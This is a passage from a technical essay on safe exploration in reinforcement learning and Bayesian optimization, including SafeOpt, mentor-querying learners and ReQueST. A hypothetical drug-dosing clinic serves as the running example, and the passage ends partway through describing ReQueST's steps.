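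If the clinic scored doses by safety alone, the lowest dose would score best, so it needs one curve for benefit and another for harm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle safety constraints that are separate from the objective.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

Even with many measurements, a learner knows each average only to within some error $\varepsilon$. From a set $S$ of safe options, it can therefore certify at most

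$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x' : f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\ \text{for some }x\in S\}.$$

Repeating this from $S_0$ until nothing new appears gives the reachable safe set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt tries only safe options and, after enough rounds, finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes at least four times as many rounds. The proof relies on the intervals narrowing while the safe set stays the same. Once every expander's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or SafeOpt has already certified the whole reachable set.

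With 10,000 patients on a dose, the 95% interval extends about 0.4 percentage points above a rate of 4%, so the clinic's first step from 30 mg is 3 mg instead of the 5 mg it would be without the error. If harm levels off at 4.4%, the later steps are about 1 mg each. If it levels off at 4.7%, the clinic stops raising the dose, although every dose on the plateau is safe.

SafeOpt's steps are "safe" only on average. They keep the rate of serious harm below the limit but cannot protect every patient. Of 10,000 patients on 35 mg, 420 would be seriously harmed, 20 more than on 30 mg.

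Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. The rat data covered 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode arrangements. They wanted to find the arrangement that produced the most muscle activity without trying bad ones, which are often painful. An algorithm without a safety rule soon tried bad arrangements, whereas SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

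### Doses the steps never reach

Suppose harm rises steadily from 4% at 30 mg to 6% at 40 mg and then falls steadily back to 4% at 50 mg, perhaps because the higher dose prevents complications of the illness. The rate never changes by more than 0.002 per mg, so the clinic's $L$ is correct. The clinic certifies 35 mg, finds that the rate there is exactly 5%, and cannot certify a higher dose. It will therefore never give 50 mg, even though that dose is as safe as 30 mg.

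No other algorithm with the same information could do better. Suppose harm instead kept rising at the same rate and reached 8% at 50 mg. The results at every dose up to 40 mg would be the same, so a learner that stays within the limit could not tell the two cases apart. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, warns that the algorithm may miss safe regions that are separate from its starting set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves its results under other kinds of noise, but likewise guarantees the best option only within part of the range.

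A learner can also get stuck when there are no dangerous actions in between. If the drug comes only in 5 mg tablets, the clinic can go from 30 to 35 mg but not on to 40 mg, because from 35 mg it can certify doses only up to 39 mg. A second starting point would help in both cases. If comparable records from another hospital showed that 50 mg was safe, the clinic could add that dose to its seed set and work outwards from it.

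### Steps that need a way back

In SafeOpt, trying one option doesn't affect which options the learner can try next. When earlier choices do affect later ones, the learner can enter a state that is harmless in itself but has no safe exit. Suppose patients tolerate 45 mg well, but become dependent on it after a month and fall dangerously ill if the clinic lowers the dose. If 45 mg then starts to damage their livers, the clinic can't safely continue or lower the dose. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore lets the learner enter a state only if the state itself has a low risk and the learner can reach it, and return from it, through other safe states.

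This is harder if actions have random results. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, study robots that may skid or slip. Their robot heads for a new state only if every state it might end up in on the way is safe and has a safe route back, even if it slips again. The robot knows how likely each kind of slip is, but not which places are dangerous. In 80 simulated trials, it moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. It reached its goal safely in every trial, while a method that planned as if every move would succeed entered a dangerous place in 65% of them.

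### Practising on something similar

A learner can certify that an action is safe without trying it if it can practise on something that works the same way. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

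Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An analogy matches each possible result $s'$ with a counterpart $\alpha(s')$ for another action $\tilde a$ in another state $\tilde s$, and limits the total difference in probability:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\le\Delta.$$

For two identical ropes at different heights, $\Delta$ is 0. The clinic might use body weight in this way. A 42 kg patient on 30 mg gets as much of the drug per kilogram as a 70 kg patient on 50 mg. If harm depends only on the dose per kilogram, the clinic can already learn from its lightest patients how 50 mg affects patients of average weight. But if light patients are often frail, the analogy could produce a false alarm.

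Roderick and colleagues' learner is told in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, but it has to find out which others lead to danger later. It first plans the route that would be best if everything uncertain turned out well. It follows this route once it has certified every action on it as safe. Until then, it tries safe actions that are analogous to the uncertified ones, or to the steps needed to return from them.

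Their proof makes five assumptions:

1. The learner starts in a safe set and can move between any two states in it without leaving.
2. It can safely reach every action from which it could safely return.
3. It can travel between states in a reasonable number of steps.
4. It knows a number $\tau$ such that any result that is possible at all has a probability of at least $\tau$.
5. For every action on the way back from a new action, it has already certified an analogous one, with $\Delta$ no greater than $\tau/4$.

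Without the fourth assumption, no number of trials would let the learner rule out a rare disaster. The fifth assumption is the most demanding, because it requires that everything the learner might need to certify has a close and safe equivalent.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a limit on the risk at each step, since even a tiny risk per step adds up over a long run. The theorem also limits the number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best safe policy.

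Roderick and colleagues tested the method on a grid of islands surrounded by danger and on a platform game in which a bad jump could be fatal. They gave the unsafe methods the same analogies.

| Method | Unsafe states, islands | Unsafe states, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores promising routes | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| Occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |
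| Roderick and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 |

Roderick and colleagues also tested versions of the other methods that were restricted to certified actions. These stayed safe too, but took many more poor steps before they found a good policy. The results are a fair test of the algorithm but not of the analogies, because the researchers wrote the analogies for games whose rules they knew.

### How far a safe zone can grow

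Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how much a learner can ever certify as safe. Their learner has an uncertain model, which lists every result the learner still considers possible for each action in each state. A feasible zone is a set of states and actions for which none of the listed results breaks a constraint or takes the learner out of the zone. Unlike Roderick and colleagues, they assume that an action always has the same result in a given state.

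Yang and colleagues prove that once the safe zone is as large as the model allows, it can grow only if the learner rules out some possible results of actions outside it. But all the learner's data come from inside the zone, so it needs an assumption, such as a smoothness bound, that connects results inside to results outside. Their method alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and removing from the model every result that contradicts the data or the smoothness bound. The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after a finite number of rounds, at what they call an equilibrium. The final zone may still be smaller than the true safe zone.

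In the first experiment, the learner controlled an object moving along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. The true value of $L$ was 1.73.

| Assumed $L$ | Rounds | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

A slightly larger $L$ only slowed the learner down, but at $L$ = 2.00 it could hardly get started. The clinic would see a similar sudden change with 5 mg tablets. With $L$ = 0.002 per mg it can go from 30 to 35 mg, but with $L$ = 0.0021 it can't take even that step. The size of the starting region mattered just as much. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of the region where the learner knew the true results, the share it found fell from 100% to 0.44%.

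The method never broke a constraint in the experiments. It found about 96% of the safe zone for a simulated unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may be partly due to a shortcut in the calculation, which was used because removing every impossible result from the model is NP-hard.

When the true $L$ is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with a value that is too large and lowering it gradually until the zone is big enough to be useful, without going below the true value. This advice is risky for the clinic because a smaller $L$ always certifies more doses, and the clinic may not notice that it has gone below the true value until patients on one of those doses are harmed.

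### Starting from a cautious policy

A learner may already have a policy that is safe but not very good. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Each run has a limit on expected total harm. Before each new action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the action and then following the safe policy. If the sum is below the limit, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the safe policy.

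Suppose the clinic scores side effects over a course of treatment and allows each patient 10 points. A patient has 4 points, and a week on a higher dose followed by a return to the old treatment could add at most 5. The total would be at most 9, so the clinic may try the higher dose. If the patient then has 6 points and another such week could again add 5, the total could reach 11, so the clinic returns to the old treatment. As the clinic learns more about the higher dose, its pessimistic estimate of the side effects will usually fall, and it can use the dose for longer.

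SOOPER does its riskier experiments inside a learned model of the environment, where a simulated run ends as soon as the real system would have switched to the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every real run meets the budget. They also prove that the average regret per run goes to zero as the number of runs grows. The proofs assume known smoothness limits, accurate confidence bounds, and a cautious policy that meets the budget under every model the learner considers possible. The budget limits the average cost, so an individual run can still end badly.

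In five simulated tasks, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit every time. The researchers then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER met the safety limit throughout and earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, which came from a simulator. The version they tested estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. That worked well on these tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such estimates are accurate.

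### Dose escalation in clinical trials

Doctors were exploring the unknown by safe steps long before anyone wrote an algorithm for it. A phase I trial, usually the first test of a drug in people, starts with a low dose based on animal studies and then raises it in stages. In the traditional 3+3 design, three patients get the same dose. If none of them has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of them has a severe reaction. In any other case, escalation ends.

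The design has no explicit $L$, but it relies on a similar assumption, since a tolerable dose is evidence about the next one only if harm doesn't rise too fast. Its steps are usually fixed in advance, while the clinic's steps get shorter as harm approaches the limit.

Such small groups can't distinguish the rates that matter to the clinic. A 3+3 trial moves up from a dose 97% of the time if the dose seriously harms 5% of patients, and still 79% of the time if it harms 16%. The design comes from cancer medicine, where doctors accept far more toxicity. But small groups can detect a sharp jump in harm. Suppose harm is 4.4% at 39 mg but jumps to 60% just above 40 mg. With $L$ = 0.002, the clinic would certify 42 mg. If it gave that dose to 1,000 patients before checking the results, it would seriously harm about 600 of them. A 3+3 trial would stop at 42 mg 92% of the time, after treating at most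 six patients. The clinic could therefore begin each new step with a few patients and add more only if they do well.

### How the steps go wrong

Safe exploration mainly corrects false alarms. It treats every untried action as dangerous until the evidence indicates that it is safe, so a mistaken belief that 50 mg is safe can't by itself lead the clinic to jump to that dose. But judging safety from the evidence requires a kernel, a confidence bound or a value of $L$, and a mistake in any of these can make a dangerous action look safe.

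The kernel can make a learner overconfident without any new data. A common kernel sets the correlation between the harms at two doses to $e^{-(d-d')^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, where $\lambda$ is the length scale. If the clinic knew only the exact harm at 30 mg, its uncertainty about the harm at 50 mg would be 99% of what it was before with a length scale of 10 mg, but 47% with a length scale of 40 mg. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that safety depends heavily on such settings and cites safety violations caused by wrong ones. Many researchers fix the settings in advance, but the review notes that it isn't always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

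Confidence bounds cause a similar problem. SafeOpt's proof uses

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits the complexity of $f$, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it. If both are 1 and $\delta$ is 5%, the interval in the first round extends about 90 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A learner with such wide intervals may never leave its seed set. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead, usually 2 standard deviations. This loses the guarantee, and in their simulations the true function sometimes fell outside the intervals.

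Newer formulas give much narrower intervals that are still valid, but they too require a limit on the complexity of $f$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they know about a machine, and that setting it too low led to significant safety violations in simulations. Their algorithm certifies options using only $L$ and a strict limit on the measurement noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them. Engineers may well know both limits for a machine. The clinic would have trouble with the noise limit, because each patient is either harmed or not, and even an average over many patients has no useful strict limit on its error.

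Users may also weaken a bound on purpose when the learner gets stuck. Shinde and colleagues tried this in a version of their method for continuous spaces, which also drops the guarantee of a way back. With the original bound, the robot reached its goal in 70% of 425 runs and entered a dangerous place in 7%. When it weakened the bound each time it ran out of places to explore, it reached its goal in 88% of runs and entered a dangerous place in 10%.

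A bound that is too strict may never be noticed, because the learner just stops exploring, whereas one that is too loose eventually causes injuries. If the clinic gets stuck at 42 mg, the next dose may be dangerous, $L$ may be too large, or too few patients may have taken 42 mg. Testing more patients at 42 mg would only settle whether there were too few. To find out whether the next dose is dangerous or $L$ is too large, the clinic needs information from outside its safe set, perhaps from someone who already knows what the higher doses do.

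## Asking a mentor

Suppose the software is stuck at 42 mg and can ask a senior pharmacologist which dose to give. She has worked at a hospital that uses 50 mg, and for a patient with healthy kidneys she answers "50 mg". The software can give that dose immediately, although it could not have certified the dose itself. The patient still takes a risk, but the person who chose the dose has seen its effects. Similarly, an agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking a single question of a mentor who knows the answer.

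Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that for any task people can already do, somebody knows how to avoid its traps. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write into a program, but a mentor can pass it on one case at a time. A mentor who has to answer every question might as well do the job herself, so the learner must ask less and less often and needs a rule for when to ask. That rule also affects what the learner can find out about the actions it avoids.

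### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, the learner that Cohen and colleagues designed in response to their theorem about the dangers of exploration, never explores by itself. To explore, it lets a mentor pick the action and then observes the result. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might follow. Both have finite entropy, which means that it has only a finite amount to find out. Before each step, it calculates how much it would expect its beliefs to change if the mentor took over for the next $m$ steps. Let $V_{m,k}$ be this expected information gain as it stood $k$ steps ago. Mentee hands over control with probability

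$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The weights add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. The sum includes recent values of the information gain so that the mentor has a fair chance of staying in control for all $m$ steps. Otherwise, Mentee might never see the end of a course of action that takes several steps.

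When each outcome is either good or bad, the expected gain from one more trial is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials so far. After 1,000 patients on a dose, Mentee learns about a hundredth as much from the next patient as after ten.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee asks its mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If Mentee kept asking at some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information, but there is only a finite amount to gain. Once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy earned less.

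Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor never made a dangerous mistake and Mentee's prior included the mentor's actual policy.

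Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that the rest of its behaviour is safe. If Mentee wrongly believes that 50 mg is harmless and works very well, it will give the dose without asking the mentor. The performance guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only compares Mentee with the mentor starting from the situation Mentee has already reached.

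### A learner that never goes first

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this problem by making the learner pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior also allows for a large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the learner has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

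With $L=1{,}000$, even a small suspicion is enough. If the learner assigns probability $p$ to getting −1,000 forever, the best value it can expect is $1-1{,}001p$, which falls to −1 when $p$ is about 0.2%.

Mentors also take over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would control about 6% of steps around step 100 million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner then does about as well as its best mentor, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

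Their safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise, such as "the software has just given 50 mg". If $L$ is large enough, the learner never causes such an event before a mentor has. The $L$ required doubles with each extra bit of program length. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must give 50 mg at least 36 times before the software can give it on its own.

This protects the clinic from a false assurance, but it also keeps the software from correcting a false alarm until a mentor acts despite it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that some harmless actions stay unavailable because the learner doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. Their learner is also uncomputable, so the clinic couldn't run it exactly.

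### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's learner can outperform a mediocre mentor. It works with finitely many states and actions and a list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must be "$\varepsilon$-sane" under every hypothesis. This means that she never takes an action that reduces what the learner can achieve in the long run, and that in every state she takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

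The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and plan to follow its best policy until the interval ends.
2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in this state. If so, take it. If not, let the mentor act.
3. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

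As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it doesn't lead into a trap, even if the learner has never seen her take it. Discarding hypotheses carries a small risk of dropping the true one, but if the learner never discarded any, an extremely unlikely hypothesis could keep it asking the mentor for a very long time.

Each question reveals at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and the learner starts with only $\ln N$ to find out. Kosoy uses this to show that the expected number of questions is at most

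$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon-1}\big)},$$

provided that the learner doesn't discard the true hypothesis. With ten equally likely hypotheses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, this is about 61,000 questions, however long the learner runs. The chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most 0.9%. Raising $\eta$ to 0.01 cuts the limit to about 6,100 questions but raises the limit on that risk to 9%.

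Kosoy then adjusts $\eta$ to the learner's time horizon. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth of its size and the number of questions grows about tenfold.

Suppose 10, 20, 30 and 50 mg are all safe for a certain kind of patient, but one of them works best. A mentor who picks among the four at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, even though she gives the wrong dose three times in four. A learner that always asked her would never improve. Kosoy's learner uses her choices to establish that all four doses are safe, then works out for itself which one is best.

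Her condition on the best action is a form of overlap, with the mentor's policy as the logging policy. In every state, the mentor must sometimes take the best action, but she need not try the others and must never try the dangerous ones. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory had a stricter condition, that the mentor be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

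### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

With finitely many states, a learner could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues object that in the real world the exact same situation never occurs twice. Their learner therefore has to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to similar ones, and for this they assume what they call local generalization. If $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ at time $t$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's choice there, then

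$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for any two situations $s$ and $s'$. In words, copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what she would do in this one.

Suppose $L$ is 0.001 per point of kidney score and the pharmacologist gives 50 mg to a patient with a score of 70. If the software gives 50 mg to a patient with a score of 65, the risk is within 0.5 percentage points of the risk from the dose she would have chosen for that patient. The assumption limits the harm from copying her doses, but not the harm from a dose she never gives.

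Local generalization alone is not enough. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner which asks about only a vanishing share of cases can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. For example, suppose a measurement ranges from 0 to 1, and this range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two doses is perfectly safe and which is very slightly risky. With $L=1$, the risky dose carries an average risk of only 0.0025%. But if the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million patients, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gives about 450,000 patients the risky dose. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

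The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class of fairly simple policies. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of situations for which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For "50 mg above some kidney score, 30 mg below it", $d$ is 1. They also assume that new situations are not too concentrated in any one region. (A stricter measure of simplicity removes the need for this last assumption.)

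For each new patient, their algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a dose by a weighted random vote among the policies in the class.
2. Find the most similar earlier patient for whom the software asked the mentor because the case was unfamiliar, and she chose this same dose.
3. If the distance to that patient is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is no such patient, ask the mentor, give the dose she names and store the answer.
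4. Otherwise, give the proposed dose.
5. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with her.

Suppose the software proposes 50 mg for a patient with a score of 41. It has already asked about a patient with a score of 40, but the pharmacologist chose 30 mg. That answer doesn't make 50 mg familiar, so the software asks again.

### Three steps to a guarantee

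Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee by reducing harder problems to easier ones. They start with a standard learner that receives the mentor's answer after every decision and differs from the mentor in only about $d\log T$ of $T$ decisions.

The first reduction lets this learner see only about $k$ randomly chosen answers, which multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly $T/k$. If $T$ is 100 million and the learner sees a million answers, it makes about 100 times as many mistakes.

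The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar cases. Any remaining mistake happens within distance $\varepsilon$ of a case where the mentor chose the same action, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 100 mistakes, the bound is $0.01\,L$.

The third reduction extends the result to a world where actions have lasting effects and the learner must also earn reward. The algorithm stays the same. The proof separates the reward lost by reaching worse states than the mentor would from the reward lost by acting worse in those states. If transitions and rewards also satisfy local generalization, the total regret is at most $T+1$ times the bound from the second step.

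With $n$ measurements per situation, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions. Its total added risk of catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and so does its average regret per step. For 100 million decisions, the figures are:

| Measurements per situation | Share of decisions with a question | Regret factor | Threshold $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
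| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Even 1% is a million questions. If each took a minute, a pharmacologist working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to answer them. With ten measurements, she would need about 360 years, and the learner would have to make $10^{44}$ decisions to bring the share down to 1%.

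The regret factors also leave out a multiplier of at least $L\,d\log T$. With $L$ and $d$ both equal to 1, this is about 18 for 100 million decisions. The bound for one measurement then rises from 0.01 to about 0.2, and the bound for ten measurements rises above 1, so it no longer limits the chance of a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner existing data at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. The clinic might use the pharmacologist's past prescriptions for this.

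### What the answers reveal about the avoided action

Plaut and colleagues withhold rewards from their learner because, they argue, people in the real world can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. If the pharmacologist gives the same answers, the software will behave the same way whether 50 mg harms 4% of patients or 16%. This helps because a single run satisfies the guarantee for every pattern of risk that fits local generalization. But the software learns only what she would do, so it doesn't find out what 50 mg would cause.

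The clinic can infer something about the harm if it knows how she decides. If she gives a dose only when its risk is below 5%, an answer of "50 mg" means that 50 mg carries a risk below 5% for that kind of patient. An answer of "30 mg" is much harder to interpret. She may think 50 mg is too dangerous, or that 30 mg works just as well, or she may never have considered a higher dose.

Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee with learners whose mentors can veto dangerous actions. They note that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous courses of action because they are complicated and unfamiliar, yet not recognise the danger if a learner proposed them. Copying such a mentor is safer than relying on her veto. It also follows that her avoiding an action is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

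Mentee and Kosoy's learner can find out more, because they observe what happens after the mentor acts. If the pharmacologist gives 50 mg to 1,000 patients and 40 of them suffer serious harm, such a learner can correct its estimate from 16% to about 4%, though it does so by learning from trials, which the mentor chose.

### When the mentor makes the same mistake

If the pharmacologist shares the software's mistaken belief that 50 mg is dangerous, Plaut and colleagues' learner never gives that dose. Its regret is still zero because the theory measures regret against her choices. Mentee soon has nothing more to learn from her and stops asking.

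Kosoy's learner can even become more confident in the false alarm. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either 50 mg is the best dose and the mentor gives it more than 10% of the time, or 50 mg is a trap and she never gives it. If she never answers "50 mg" in 44 questions, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below 1%. The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but under both of its hypotheses the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

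More mentors can help with this. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor, so one mentor willing to give 50 mg may be enough. But the safety theorem protects the learner only from things no mentor has done. If each of ten mentors independently has a 2% chance of wrongly believing that a disastrous dose is safe, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them believes it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if someone can formally verify that those mentors are safe.

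Plaut and colleagues reply that their mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and that in high-stakes applications people should ensure the mentor is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they say, it may be better to avoid the application. Even with an unsafe mentor, their bounds limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of a mentor who wrongly calls an action safe, but it doesn't help patients who go without a useful dose because she wrongly called it dangerous.

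### When the mentor sees more than the learner

The pharmacologist may use information that the software doesn't have. Suppose that half the patients with a certain record are robust and half are frail, which she can tell by looking at them. A 50 mg dose seriously harms 2% of the robust patients and 30% of the frail ones, so she gives it only to the robust patients. The software can't distinguish the two groups from their records, and its data show a harm rate of 2% at 50 mg. It therefore starts giving that dose to everyone with that record, which seriously harms 16% of them.

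This is a failure of unconfoundedness, and all these guarantees exclude it by assuming that the mentor's policy depends only on what the learner can also see. Plaut and colleagues describe full observability as a standard but limiting assumption. If the pharmacologist gives different answers for patients whose records match, she may be using information that isn't in them. The clinic can watch for such differences, then ask her what she looked at and record that too.

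### When an unfamiliar case looks familiar

The rule for unfamiliar cases works only if the learner measures similarity correctly. Suppose the software compares patients by age and kidney score but ignores their other medicines. A patient who takes a drug that interacts badly with a 50 mg dose may then look like one the pharmacologist has already approved for that dose, so the software doesn't ask about the new patient.

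Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. A learner that compares only sizes will see spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as alike, but a better description of the situation would distinguish them. Their learner doesn't need to know $L$ or have the whole description, but it needs accurate distances. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

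Experiments show how hard it is to know when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each learner had mastered easier tasks without an expert, then faced new tasks in which it could hand control to an expert for a penalty. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, simple measures of the learner's own confidence clearly outperformed a detector trained to spot unfamiliar inputs. The experts were programs, and methods were scored on reward minus the penalty for asking, so a method could score well and still miss a rare catastrophe.

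*INSIGHT* (2025) tests ways for robots to detect that they need help. A detector trained on detailed examples was right 89% of the time, while a rule that asked for help whenever the robot's uncertainty passed a threshold was right only 48% of the time. Most of the difference came from the rule's unnecessary requests. The detector missed 22% of the cases in which the robot needed help, and the rule missed 18%. In a clinic, unnecessary questions would waste the pharmacologist's time, but failing to ask a necessary one could kill a patient.

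### How the mentor learned

A mentor may have learned to avoid 50 mg the same way the software did. Suppose she once gave it to five patients. Even if the true rate of serious harm is 4%, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them was seriously harmed. If one was, and she never used the dose again, her advice is an example of the hot stove effect. The clinic should therefore ask how many patients she has seen on 50 mg, as well as which dose she would choose.

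Her experience also may not apply to the patients the software brings to her. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions by others. A pharmacologist who has always managed her own patients safely may never have seen one who has spent a month on 42 mg, and may not know how to change the dose safely.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves their care, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial learners may need a theory of parenting.

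Parents can pass on knowledge that earlier generations acquired, sometimes by being badly hurt. With a new drug, there may be no such knowledge. If nobody has ever taken 50 mg, the pharmacologist has to judge that dose from laboratory results, related drugs and patients on lower doses. She may interpret this evidence better than the software does, but ten experts who have all read the same reports can easily make the same mistake. To check their judgement without giving anyone the dose, the clinic would need a simulation it had reason to trust.

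## Learning from simulated and hypothetical outcomes

The clinic can use a simulation to test the 50 mg dose on simulated patients. This requires a world model, a program that takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. The learner tries the dangerous action in the model, observes the predicted result, and adjusts its beliefs or policy before it treats real patients. It can repeat the trial as often as needed without hurting anyone. Whether the result holds for real patients depends on where the model's predictions about that action come from.

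### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, in which a person judges imagined behaviour so that the agent doesn't have to try it. They used simple two-dimensional games. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, then tested it in a 3D video game that stood in for the real world. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. The method has six steps:

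1. People explore the platform while trying to stay away from the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each on this and recorded about 15,000 clips of up to 15 seconds.
2. A neural network learns from the clips to predict what the agent will see after each action. This network is the simulator.
3. The simulator produces videos of random behaviour. A person draws a curve under each video to rate it from moment to moment, with high values near an apple and the lowest value as soon as the agent gets close to the edge.
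4. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings from the images.
5. The computer searches for behaviour that the reward model rates especially high or low. A person rates videos of this behaviour too, and the reward model learns from the new ratings.
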